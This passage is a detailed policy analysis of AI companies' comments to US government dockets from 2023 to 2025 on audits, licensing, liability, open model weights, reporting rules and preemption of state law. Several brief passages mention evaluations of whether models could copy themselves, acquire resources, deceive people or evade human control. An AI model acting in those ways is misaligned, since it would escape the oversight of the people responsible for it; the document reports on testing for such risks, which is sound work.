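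BSA, whose members included Microsoft and IBM, did not list licensing among its four main themes, although Microsoft publicly supported it that summer. Most of BSA's members sold business software and were unlikely to train frontier models, so they had little to gain from licensing and perhaps something to fear if it spread. SIIA was closer to Google. It cited Google as an example of its members' work on accountability and recommended Google's definition of a high-risk system as a good starting point. That definition covers systems meant for uses that could significantly harm people or property or endanger access to essential services. It therefore depends on intended use, while OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to regulate some models based on their capabilities.

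### What auditors would need to see

Anthropic explained that outside auditors need more access to a model than ordinary customers have. A model that fails at a task may succeed after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of that task. A criminal with a copy of the model could fine-tune it, so an auditor who can't will underestimate the danger.

The simplest solution would be to give auditors the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, though, and Anthropic said it could not keep them secure if outside companies regularly used them. Its compromise was an interface that would let auditors fine-tune the model without holding the weights. It was building one for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that had been testing since November 2022 whether Anthropic's models could "survive and spread" by copying themselves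 and acquiring resources. Anthropic expected some future tests to need the weights themselves, particularly tests that examine a model's inner workings.

The work with ARC also showed how much auditors depended on the company they were auditing. Anthropic's staff knew best how to get the most out of its models, so they had to spend a lot of time helping. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict of interest. It suggested that developers and auditors temporarily exchange staff, which would spread the expertise but might also make the auditors more sympathetic to the developers.

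BSA treated access mainly as a reason to avoid outside audits. An auditor might need trade secrets or customers' personal data, and giving an auditor access to the AI system could create security risks. Anthropic had the same concerns but proposed ways to address them, such as vetting auditors, holding them to security standards and sharing only high-level results publicly. BSA's internal assessment might be an adequate substitute for an outside audit of a lender's software. It is less reassuring for a model that might be able to copy itself, because the public would have to rely entirely on the developer's own account.

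### Liability

Companies had much less to say about who should pay for harm. OpenAI did not address the question in its filing, except to note that many existing laws already applied to its products. SIIA argued that liability fell outside the subject altogether, citing a definition of "accountability" that US and EU officials had recently agreed on and that does not mention compensation for injuries. This argument is weak because a definition does not determine what the government should examine.

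Anthropic opposed making developers solely responsible for every harm, since they could not predict or control all the uses of a general-purpose model. It wanted the law to divide responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and end users, depending on factors such as how much a customer had modified the model. Google had made a similar argument about control in its earlier white paper.

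But Anthropic also suggested that "carefully tailored" liability could penalise companies that fail to evaluate their systems adequately and disclose the risks. A company that is liable only for dangers it knew about may prefer not to look for them, and a penalty for inadequate evaluation would give it a reason to look.

Other filers approached the same problem by rewarding companies that test their own systems. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted any law on algorithmic bias to include a defence for companies that had done such testing and tried to fix what they found. Johnson & Johnson, in a passage that Imbue quotes, preferred "find-and-fix" rules to "find-and-fine" rules unless there was significant wrongdoing. Such a defence encourages testing, but it can leave an injured person without compensation when the company tested carefully and the harm happened anyway.

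The Chamber was tougher on developers than might be expected, perhaps because many of its members buy AI instead of building it. It said developers should not be able to shift all responsibility to a customer who had used the AI as instructed, and should have to provide instructions detailed enough for responsible use.

Senator Richard Durbin made the strongest demand for liability, writing on behalf of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an accountability system must include the possibility of civil lawsuits where AI causes harm. In the letter, which Imbue reproduces in part, Durbin suggested looking for gaps that strict liability might fill and opposed efforts to exempt AI companies. Imbue argued that making companies responsible for the consequences of what they build restrains them much more than an audit requirement does. It thought "risk-based" regulation suited companies because such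 regulation emphasised internal assessments over lawsuits.

The table compares five of the filings.

| Filer | Outside testing or audits | Registration or licence | Responsibility for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory red teaming before release, once good outside testers exist | Registration of training runs above 10^26 operations | Shared among developers, deployers and users |
| OpenAI | Increasingly valuable, but many open questions | Both, for future models | Silent |
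| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Against mandatory third-party audits | Silent | Developers cannot pass all of it to customers who follow instructions |
| SIIA | Only for high-risk systems, field by field | Against general approval before sale | A separate subject |
| BSA | Too early to require; internal assessments instead | Not among its main themes | Separate duties for developers and deployers |

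### Would licensing protect the largest developers?

Licensing appeals most to companies that can easily get a licence. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a start-up as for a large company, so strict rules can protect large companies from competition. In this docket, filers mostly made this argument about regulation or audits in general, rather than licensing. SIIA warned that burdensome rules would keep small and midsize firms from competing with large technology companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that audits can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that some small firms might respond by merging with others or staying out of the market. Luis Barrera, who ran Splyt, a small transport technology company, asked NTIA to remember that "heavy regulations" slow start-ups down.

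The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained in *Google comes out against a ‘Department of A.I.’* that regulators were treating new AI tools as "guilty until proven innocent" and would put them through a costly certification process before anyone could sell them.

These objections apply more strongly to licensing than to audits, because an audit costs money but a developer without a licence cannot legally build the model. If approval takes a year, a start-up may run out of money while it waits, whereas an established company can fund itself by selling its existing models.

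The usual reply to concerns about the burden on small developers is that a threshold would exempt them. OpenAI wanted the extra duties to apply to companies with computing resources on the unusual scale of its own, and said that any new rules should preserve everyone's ability to compete. Anthropic wrote that a model's weights may represent tens of millions of dollars of computing. As a rough illustration, a $300,000 audit would add 1% to the cost of a $30 million training run but take 15% of a start-up's $2 million budget. If the rule applied only to the larger developer, the start-up could carry on as before, perhaps building its product on someone else's model.

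This is a good answer for small companies that intend to stay small. It does less for a challenger that wants to overtake OpenAI, because that company must eventually cross the threshold with less money and fewer lawyers than the companies already above it. OpenAI's version would burden challengers somewhat less than a fixed limit, since a company could catch up with existing safe models before it needed a licence.

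The reply also applies to only part of Anthropic's plan. Its registration rule would exempt small training runs, but once the risk threshold existed, Anthropic wanted evaluations to be mandatory for all models, so even a small developer with a harmless model would have to show that it was safe. The burden would depend on the price of the test, and Anthropic did say that auditors' assessments should be "robust but lightweight". It also wanted the government to fund computing power for researchers outside the large companies, because otherwise a handful of private firms would control AI's future.

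Licensing would benefit OpenAI, but the docket can't establish whether OpenAI proposed it for that reason. The benefit to OpenAI also doesn't settle whether licensing is a good idea. Licences for airlines and drug makers keep out competitors too, and most people accept this because the alternative is more dangerous. The case for AI licences therefore depends on how dangerous future models are likely to be, and on whether a less burdensome rule, such as registration with mandatory tests, would reduce the danger as much.

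### NTIA's recommendations

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* came out on 27 March 2024, after a presidential order on AI had assigned testing work to several agencies. NTIA described accountability as a chain in which companies disclose information about their systems, independent evaluators use it to test those systems, and regulation, lawsuits or the market impose consequences for failures.

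On audits, NTIA sided with neither Anthropic nor the trade associations. It recommended that agencies work with interested groups on guidelines for audits and auditors, which partly answered BSA's complaint about missing standards. It also recommended that agencies require independent evaluations "as needed" for high-risk systems and classes of models, using new legal powers if necessary. It said some systems should be evaluated or certified before release and on a continuing basis afterwards. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported that Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, compared this to the financial audits of public companies. He said the government "ought to require" audits of the highest-risk systems, such as those that directly affect people's physical safety or health.

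NTIA wanted agencies to judge risk by how and where people use a system, an approach closer to Google's and SIIA's than to Anthropic's. It did not recommend a risk threshold like Anthropic's or a general licence for frontier models. It also suggested national registries of high-risk deployments, harmful incidents and audits, and wanted federal contractors to follow sound practices for managing AI. The report only advised the rest of the government, so its recommendations were not binding.

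The Center for Data Innovation still thought NTIA's call for independent audits went too far. Its analyst Hodan Omaar said that companies should hire developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks would adapt better to a fast-changing technology, according to ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024).

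NTIA rejected SIIA's view that liability lay outside accountability, and listed lawsuits among the consequences at the end of its accountability chain. But it advised only that agencies work with interested groups to "make recommendations" about how existing liability rules apply to AI and whether to supplement them. It did not say how developers and deployers should divide liability for harm, or whether any AI system should come under strict liability.

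## Late 2023 and 2024: comments on open weights, federal purchasing and reporting rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed NTIA to study open weights, OMB to write rules for the government's own use of AI, NIST to write guidance on testing, and the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest training runs. All four asked for comments over the following year, and companies that had supported accountability in general now had to say which duties they would accept.

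The order also included catastrophic risk in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Companies that discussed such dangers in 2024 had therefore been asked about them, unlike companies that commented in 2018 or 2019.

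### The open-weights docket

NTIA (2024) asked what the government should do about dual-use models whose weights anyone can download. The comment period ran from 26 February to 27 March. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complained that it was too short. NTIA counted 332 comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362.

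Publishing a model's weights has large benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, researchers can study its inner workings, and a small company can adapt it instead of paying to train one. But the developer cannot take the weights back, see what people do with them, or stop anyone from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) cites research showing that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, or under $50,000 for a model that cost $5 million to train.

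Almost nobody in the docket thought the models of early 2024 were catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI (2024) reported that its study of GPT-4 found no significant added risk of biological attack. Google said that current open models showed no sign of an immediate potential for extreme harm. Even MIRI, which had been warning about advanced AI since before the 2016 docket, wrote in the summary of its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that current systems were probably too limited to cause a catastrophe. Commenters disagreed about future models, and about how much evidence the government should need before restricting one.

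### Marginal risk

Most of the industry filings relied on the idea of *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton had set out a method for assessing it that February. According to SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024), an analyst first identifies a threat, then assesses how bad it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how easily people could defend against the increase, and states the limits of the analysis.

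In phishing, for example, criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Suppose they defraud 1,000 people a year with messages they write themselves, 1,080 when they also have closed models, which refuse some requests, and 1,100 when they have an open model as well. The marginal risk of the open model is 100 victims compared with the older tools, but only 20 compared with a world that already has closed models. The method is meant to prevent the mistake of blaming the open model for all 1,100.

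Meta (2024), the owner of Facebook and developer of the open Llama models, used phishing as its example and put the marginal risk at roughly zero. It argued that criminals don't need AI to write the emails, that harm arises only when someone acts on one, and that the best defences, such as multifactor authentication, work however the email was written. This is good advice about defences, but it doesn't show that the number of victims stays the same. A tool that writes more convincing messages in more languages could increase that number, even though each victim still has to click.

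The added risk from open models depends heavily on the threat. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute whose researchers filed jointly with Princeton's, found that open models at the time added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use AI too. It found the added risk "considerable" for sexual images of real people made without their consent. SIIA and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, both wanted Congress to make it a crime to create or spread those images. Their remedy put no new duty on developers, even though these images were the best-documented harm in the docket.

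One of the two weaknesses of marginal risk as a test for catastrophe is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If every new open model adds 20 victims compared with the models already available, ten releases add 200, though no single release looks serious. Google raised a version of this concern, warning that developers might neglect the cumulative effect of their releases.

The other issue is when the government should act. Stability AI argued in its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that "the standard of proof should be higher than speculation" before the government departs from its usual approach to technology. That standard is reasonable when officials can observe a harm and then correct it, but much less so for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because nobody can recall the weights once there is evidence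 of harm. MIRI added that there was no reliable way to determine a model's capabilities before training it, or to rule out unexpected ones afterwards.

### What developers would accept

OpenAI proposed that developers of models costing "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" assess them for catastrophic risk and reduce any high risk before release, whether or not they publish the weights. It based the proposal on its own Preparedness Framework, under which it scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in areas including cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, persuasion and autonomous operation. It promised not to deploy a model that remained above medium after safeguards, and not to train one it rated critical unless it could reduce the risk to medium.

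OpenAI said that testers of open-weight models should also fine-tune them as a malicious user might. In 2023, Anthropic had wanted outside auditors to be able to do the same.

OpenAI wanted to exempt cheaper models, for which testing might take up a substantial part of the budget. Stability AI reported that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train and estimated that a new language model with 70 billion parameters would cost nearly $5 million. The exemption would clearly cover the 70-billion-parameter model, and perhaps even GPT-4.

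A threshold in dollars also weakens with time. Stability AI cited research showing that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. If it halves every nine months and the price of computing stays the same, matching a $200 million model would cost $12.5 million after three years, and the new model would be exempt. OpenAI could reply that by then everyone would know from the first model how dangerous such a system was, but this would help only if someone acted on that knowledge.

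OpenAI expected capabilities to spread anyway, so it wanted society to prepare. It suggested giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and helping public health systems detect outbreaks. These are good ideas regardless of what happens to open weights. They also move part of the work of preventing a disaster from the developer to hospitals, power companies and DNA suppliers.

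Google was more cautious than OpenAI about open weights. It believed that for some future models there should be "a strong presumption against making their weights openly available". It suggested that developers might have to offer their most capable models through a controlled interface for an extended period without major safety incidents before releasing the weights. It wanted governments to help define dangerous capabilities, with thresholds that would trigger more testing or tighter security.

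Google had already run such tests on Gemma, its family of small open models. Its staff fine-tuned the models to behave as badly as possible, measured how close they came to dangerous skills in weapons, cyberattacks and copying themselves, and found nothing of concern.

Google's position had changed. In 2016 it considered much discussion of AI's long-term implications speculative, and in 2021 it advised NIST to concentrate on risks that could be effectively estimated. Now it wanted policies to guard against "extreme risks" from models that might deceive people or replicate themselves, and it argued for planning ahead because AI's effects were difficult to predict. NTIA's question doesn't fully explain the change, because Meta answered the same question very differently.

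When NTIA asked which risks of open weights were the most severe, Meta answered that it would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries kept supporting them. It warned that American companies would lose their lead to foreign developers, including Chinese ones, whose models might not reflect American values. Meta opposed "hard law at this time", preferring common standards, voluntary commitments and more money for the US AI Safety Institute, a new NIST body that would develop tests for advanced models. It also supported bipartisan federal legislation, largely to prevent conflicting rules across the country.

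Meta wanted developers to keep deciding for themselves how to release their models, if at all. It did not claim that every model should be open. It had withheld the weights of Audiobox, which generates speech, because people might use it to impersonate others, and it thought researchers should sometimes get a very advanced model before the public does.

Meta's argument that closed models aren't necessarily safer is only partly convincing. Thieves can steal a closed model's weights, as Meta pointed out, but they may not share them, and if the chance of theft is, say, 10%, the weights still have a 90% chance of staying private. Publishing the weights removes that chance. Meta's better argument is that outsiders find and fix flaws in open models, and it listed resulting improvements to Llama 2.

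Stability AI made the most direct attack on licensing. It objected to a bipartisan proposal in Congress to license models as capable as GPT-4, and to another proposal that it said would cover at least 250 existing open models. It said licensing before development or release was "not supportable on the evidence available", and compared such licences to the government's earlier attempts to control the publication of encryption software, which courts had examined under the First Amendment. Center for Data Innovation (2024) drew the same comparison. Encryption shows how hard it is to control software that other countries can also write, but because it mainly protects people, it is a poor guide to how dangerous AI models could be.

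According to the Open Source Initiative's summary of its comment, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the dangers of open models, especially from AI companies trying to protect themselves from competition. The suspicion is fair, because OpenAI mostly sold access to closed models and Google released the weights of only small models, so limits on opening the most advanced models would hurt both companies less than they would hurt Meta. But Andreessen Horowitz's own investments gave it a similar interest in opposing such limits. Filers' positions on restrictions followed their business models closely enough that neither side's view is good evidence of how dangerous open weights are.

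The table compares five of the filings.

| Filer | Duties it accepted | What it wanted voluntary, narrower or moved | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Assessment and safeguards before release for the costliest models | Exemption for cheaper models; voluntary work with the AI Safety Institute | Neither ruled out nor certain to be imminent |
| Google | Extra testing above capability thresholds | Responsibility for misuse usually with the company closest to the user | Strong presumption against opening some future models |
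| Meta | Common evaluations; a minimum privacy duty for all developers | No new hard law yet; rules focused on end use | Assess the risk added to existing tools |
| Stability AI | Duties in proportion to the risk of each application | No licensing; separate duties for developers and deployers | Little evidence of added weapons risk |
| SIIA | Risk assessments by developers and those who adapt their models | Direct oversight only for narrowly defined dual-use models | Some risks more speculative than proven |

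SIIA tried to narrow the order's coverage by arguing that a very large model should not count as dual-use if its safeguards made it extremely difficult to modify for weapons development, cyberattacks or escaping control. This reading is a stretch, because the order's definition covers models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards". SIIA's best argument is that the definition also requires dangerous performance or *easy* modification, so a model that was truly hard to modify might fall outside it. Few models with open weights would meet that test, because fine-tuning them is cheap.

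### From licensing to voluntary frameworks

Microsoft (2024) asked for "voluntary risk-based and outcome-focused frameworks" for releasing models, to set expectations while international standards were being developed. In July 2023 it had committed to supporting a licensing regime for highly capable models. OpenAI had also supported licences, but its 2024 comment does not mention them and instead "strongly" supports the AI Safety Institute's voluntary approach.

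Neither company renounced licensing, and OpenAI's head of policy planning still spoke that spring of a regulatory framework for widespread models. A company can also favour licences for future models and voluntary guidance for present ones. But NTIA had asked what role the government should have in setting standards and in supporting or restricting open weights, so both companies could easily have repeated the proposal. OpenAI still said that developers "should" assess catastrophic risk, but it described a norm rather than a legal duty, since it named no agency to check the assessment and no penalty for skipping it.

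The trade associations changed their positions less, because they had never supported licensing. According to the Open Source Initiative, BSA asked NTIA not to restrict open models and to base any policy on empirical evidence, and the Chamber wanted decisions based on "sound science". Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, wanted the government to allow open weights even for the most advanced models and to place most obligations on deployers.

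### Liability for open models

Google argued that the company closest to a product's end use should usually be responsible for harm, because a developer that publishes weights cannot see what people do with them. It wanted NTIA to explore such liability rules while keeping a way to ensure that developers follow good safety practices. This extended the argument about control from Google's earlier white paper.

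The argument works well for ordinary business customers but badly for catastrophic misuse. If a bank fine-tunes an open model to give financial advice and the advice is bad, the bank chose that use and could have tested the model first. If the closest user is a terrorist, there is nobody worth suing, and the developer's decision to publish the model may have been the last point at which a responsible company could have prevented the attack. Lack of control also seems a weaker excuse when the developer chose to give it up.

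Stability AI preferred ordinary product liability, applied according to the relationships between the companies involved. The company worried that new rules might assume a developer controls its customers, as a developer can when it sells access to a closed model.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, took that difference further and wanted developers of closed models to bear greater responsibilities than developers of open ones, according to the news report *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models*. It also suggested a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that complete approved testing or certification. The Center for Data Innovation wanted policymakers to "neither penalize nor favor open models", a neutral position that suited a group supported by Google, Microsoft and Meta, which disagreed about openness.

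### NTIA's decision to monitor

NTIA published its conclusions in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). The report used marginal risk as its standard, comparing open models with other existing technologies, including closed models. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

It therefore advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. Officials would collect evidence, using compulsory audits and disclosures if appropriate, and develop thresholds for concern. They would also measure how long open models take to match the best closed ones. If the evidence showed serious enough risks, the government could restrict access to some models.

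The delay before an open model catches up with a closed one is worth measuring because it is roughly the warning time if dangerous skills appear in the closed model first. Stability AI estimated that an open model once took about 28 months to approach the performance of GPT-2, while Llama 2 rivalled the much newer GPT-3.5 in about eight. Eight months is enough to run tests and perhaps warn the operators of critical infrastructure, but probably not enough to pass a law.

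NTIA recommended no restriction for the time being, which was what Meta and Stability AI most wanted, and kept open the possibility of the thresholds that Google favoured. It acknowledged the main weakness of this approach, which was that without better research and monitoring, evidence justifying a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model.

### Federal agencies as customers

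OMB's draft memo of November 2023 proposed requirements for federal agencies' own use of AI, whereas its 2020 guidance had told agencies to be careful about regulating private companies. For AI that affects people's safety or rights, an agency would have to complete an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and get an independent evaluation. An agency that could not meet these requirements would generally have to stop using the system.

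These duties would still affect vendors. A veterans' hospital that buys software to predict which patients are about to get worse can't write a useful assessment unless the vendor explains what data the model was trained on and where it failed in testing.

The vendors mainly objected to the memo's scope. SIIA reported that many commenters had questioned OMB's definitions of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which decided what products would need the extra work. SIIA asked NTIA to define the terms when it used them, and objected to NTIA listing online platforms beside areas such as health care and criminal justice.

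Companies were fairly supportive of the assessments as long as the agency did them. Meta told NTIA that government uses of AI in social security, policing and the military should meet a higher standard of risk assessment, transparency and accountability than other uses. Google said that a supplier of a multipurpose system could explain how it was built and where it should work, but was poorly placed to assess the risks of a particular deployment. That division of labour is reasonable for the hospital, provided the supplier's explanation includes the system's failures.

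Disclosure was more contentious. Meta opposed any requirement to give outsiders unrestricted access to everything behind a model, including its training data, and argued that such access would greatly increase the risk to privacy. A summary of the data and test results would avoid most of that risk and often be enough for an agency's assessment. Meta's objection is therefore a good argument against handing over entire datasets, but not against disclosure in general.

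OMB issued the final memo on 28 March 2024, the day after the open-weights docket closed, and kept the central duties. A day later it asked for comments on how agencies should buy AI. That autumn it issued a second memo, which told agencies to use their contracts to get the information they needed for testing and risk management. Vendors would therefore have to disclose that information as a condition of sale, and a company that disliked this could decline to bid.

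Neither exercise dealt much with catastrophic risk. The first memo covered AI that controls dams or power grids, but not national security systems, and focused mainly on harm to the people an agency serves. The Trump administration replaced both memos in April 2025. It merged the two categories into a single "high-impact" category and kept the requirements for impact assessments and testing before use. These duties fell mainly on deployers, as industry had wanted.

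### Guidance on misuse

In July 2024 the AI Safety Institute published a draft voluntary guide to managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a planned model, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk, and release the model only once they had the risk under control. After release, it advised them to watch for misuse, respond to it and publish information about their safeguards.

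Most large developers had requested voluntary guidance from the Institute a few months earlier. OpenAI wanted the government to bring together experts on cyberattacks and infrastructure to agree on the most important threats and build realistic tests for them. Google wanted the safety institutes to convene experts and set standards for evaluations. Meta wanted the Institute to have more money and work faster.

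Stability AI was warier of the Institute's priorities. It wanted the guidance to apply to everyone who adapts or deploys a model, not only the original developer, and to cover everyday failures as well as "frontier" risks. It also wanted tests for image, video and audio models, which had received less attention than tests for language models.

The draft was harder for open developers to follow because they cannot suspend a suspicious user once they have published a model's weights. OpenAI, which sells access to its models, told NTIA that it and Microsoft had stopped several state-backed hacking groups by cutting off their access. SIIA had already warned that developers of open models would struggle to comply with commitments that make them responsible for how others use a model. The difficulty is real, but the same lack of control is why open weights may be more dangerous, so exempting open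 developers from monitoring would not by itself make their models safer.

The Institute took comments until September and published a second draft in January 2025. The new draft gave more weight to marginal risk, added advice on open models, and discussed the roles of other companies in the supply chain. All three changes were in line with what Meta, Microsoft and SIIA had told NTIA. The draft still covered catastrophic risk, with new detailed appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological misuse. The second comment period ended in March, after a new administration had taken office.

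### The reporting rule

Of the four measures, only the Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have put a direct legal duty on developers. A company that trained a dual-use model using more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do so within six months, would have had to report to the government every quarter on its training work, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. Comments closed on 11 October.

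The rule resembled the first step of the plan that Anthropic had sent NTIA in 2023, which set its threshold at the same number of operations. The rest of that plan was much stronger than the rule. Commerce would learn the results of a developer's tests but would not require outside testers. It would also have no power to stop a release, so a developer could report that its model had performed alarmingly well at designing pathogens and still publish the weights.

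The open-weights docket has the best evidence of how developers viewed the threshold, because NTIA had asked specifically whether 10^26 operations was a useful measure of risk. Meta said it was not, since a smaller model could be just as dangerous after fine-tuning. SIIA wanted "qualitative metrics" instead. Stability AI called such thresholds "coarse proxies" and worried that reporting might lead to licensing. Google preferred thresholds based on capabilities, perhaps with narrow computing limits for frontier models. It also urged Commerce to be cautious about restricting releases until definitions were more precise.

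Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, as they said, but that is a stronger objection to a ban than to a reporting rule. If the threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, a ban deprives people of something useful, while a reporting rule requires a wealthy company to do some paperwork. Because the rule also covered planned models, it needed a threshold that developers could apply in advance, as did Anthropic's registration plan. A qualitative standard, such as whether a model might substantially help someone build a weapon, would leave each developer to decide whether it had to report.

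The rule is therefore a good test of the positions from 2023. Meta, Stability AI and SIIA had not proposed registration for frontier models, so their criticism of the threshold did not reverse an earlier position. Microsoft and OpenAI had supported much stronger controls than quarterly reports, but by March 2024 both were emphasising voluntary work. Judging by its 2023 plan, Anthropic had the least reason to object, since the rule's requirements were weaker than those it had proposed, but this does not show that Anthropic supported the rule.

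President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule, so the department never had to settle the argument over the threshold.

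## 2025: the AI Action Plan comments

Three days after revoking Biden's order, President Trump signed a new one that called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. From 6 February to 15 March 2025, the government accepted public comments on what the plan should contain. It asked how to sustain American "dominance" in AI, and companies answered in the same terms. OpenAI quoted Trump's order on the first page of its comment, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *USCC AI Action Plan 31425* (2025) quoted it approvingly near the top.

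In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which anyone could download and which OpenAI considered about as good as several American models. Technology companies were using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

Most of the large developers wanted lighter regulation and more electricity, training data and government contracts. Several still discussed biological weapons and cyberattacks, but now presented them as "national security" risks. Anyone who searched these filings only for "safety" would miss much of their discussion of catastrophic risk.

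### OpenAI's proposed exchange

Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the company's 15-page filing (2025). OpenAI proposed that AI companies give the federal government "learnings and access, where appropriate" in exchange for relief from state AI bills. OpenAI counted 781 such bills so far that year.

Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participants would help the government stay informed about AI risks and about capabilities useful to the country. Federal agencies would set up AI testing sites on their own secure premises. The government would also coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and protecting them against national security risks.

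In return, OpenAI wanted the government to provide:

- liability protections for participating companies, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models
- classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and Chinese economic espionage
- strong protection for any information that companies share
- an easier path to government contracts, including national security work
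- a single "front door" to the government at the Commerce Department, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute

OpenAI gave California's SB 1047 as one example of the state rules it had in mind. That bill would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that only Congress could preempt state law.

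OpenAI did not specify what a company must do to count as "participating", and the value of this exchange to the public depends on that definition. A developer could avoid a state safety law by giving one briefing a year, if that were enough to qualify. If developers had to submit every frontier model for federal testing and fix whatever the testers found, the requirements might be stricter than those in many state bills.

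In 2023 OpenAI had supported licences for future models, but its new federal scheme was optional. That difference goes beyond wanting one federal licence instead of fifty state ones, which would have been consistent with its earlier position. OpenAI also asked for protection from a particular kind of binding safety law, which is much stronger evidence of a changed position than its silence on licensing in 2024. It listed among its principles that developers should follow "common-sense technical standards" and be "held accountable when they don't", but it didn't say who would hold them accountable or how this would fit with protection from liability.

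### One federal rule instead of fifty

Several other commenters shared OpenAI's support for preemption. Google, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. IBM (2025) warned that state bills were "poised to wreak havoc on America's domestic AI industry" and wanted Congress to act soon, because some of the bills could take effect in 2026. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study of the docket, reports that Meta complained of an "unworkable regulatory environment" and lists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce among the supporters of preemption.

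These companies agreed on what to remove but proposed different replacements. IBM suggested a federal law with "light touch" documentation and transparency requirements for high-risk uses. Google wanted a national framework for frontier models focused on national security. OpenAI wanted its voluntary partnership. Under all three proposals, a state legislator worried about biological weapons would lose a binding law, and would get a binding replacement aimed at that danger only if Google's framework were mandatory.

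ITI had complained about conflicting state privacy laws in 2018, and the argument against conflicting state AI laws is similar. The cost of compliance depends on how much the laws differ, rather than how many there are. Suppose ten states each require a safety report that costs $100,000 to prepare. If all ten accept the same report, the developer pays about $100,000, but if each requires different tests and definitions, it could pay $1 million. A company like IBM, which sells software for many uses to customers everywhere, could face this problem many times over. For a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, even $1 million is small. OpenAI's count of 781 is also a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, since it covers proposed bills on any AI subject, not enacted laws on frontier models.

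Some groups wanted states to keep experimenting. Carvão and colleagues found that industry and civil society were clearly divided on this issue. They quote the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which observed that state legislatures had "begun to grapple with questions of fairness".

Anthropic (2025) did not ask for preemption in its national security recommendations. That July, its *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* expressed a preference for a single national standard. But it called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "too blunt an instrument" and opposed stopping states from acting if the federal government failed to. Anthropic's position, then, was that a federal standard had to come before preemption, and this condition became more important as the campaign for preemption continued.

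### China, chips and stolen weights

Companies cited competition with China to support very different policies. OpenAI argued that state laws helped China because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That objection would apply to almost any American safety rule, including a federal one. OpenAI also cited competition with China to argue for training on copyrighted work, writing that without fair use "the race for AI is effectively over".

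Meta argued that export controls on open weights would "only serve to weaken U.S. interests", as Carvão and colleagues report. IBM agreed that controls should cover hardware and not weights. It reasoned that the United States gains influence over the technology if developers around the world build on American open models. OpenAI thought the country needed both open and closed models, and that controls on weights, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against spreading it.

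Anthropic wanted export restrictions on "certain model weights" and much tighter controls on chips. Under a rule issued in January 2025, buyers in many countries could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without government review. Ten buyers working together could therefore get almost 17,000 chips to smuggle. Anthropic wanted a lower limit. It also wanted controls on the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia sold to China, because it was good at running models that had already been trained.

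Google and OpenAI wanted parts of the same rule loosened. Google, a large cloud provider with a commercial reason to object, said the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to remove the caps on how much computing power each country could buy. Anthropic had less to lose from limits on chip exports, which could badly hurt its foreign rivals.

Anthropic linked chip export controls to the security of its own model weights. Export controls make it harder for China to train a powerful model, but a thief who steals a finished American model doesn't need the chips to train it. The theft could be quick. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit in about four and a half hours.

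To prevent the theft of model weights, Anthropic asked the government to share intelligence with frontier developers, speed up security clearances, and have NIST write physical and computer security standards for the places where models are trained and run. It also wanted standards for encrypting weights even while they are in use. Government purchasing requirements would give companies an incentive to follow some of these measures. Anthropic did not ask for a general legal duty to secure weights, although it thought the theft of even one model could significantly harm the whole export control system.

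### Anthropic's case for required testing

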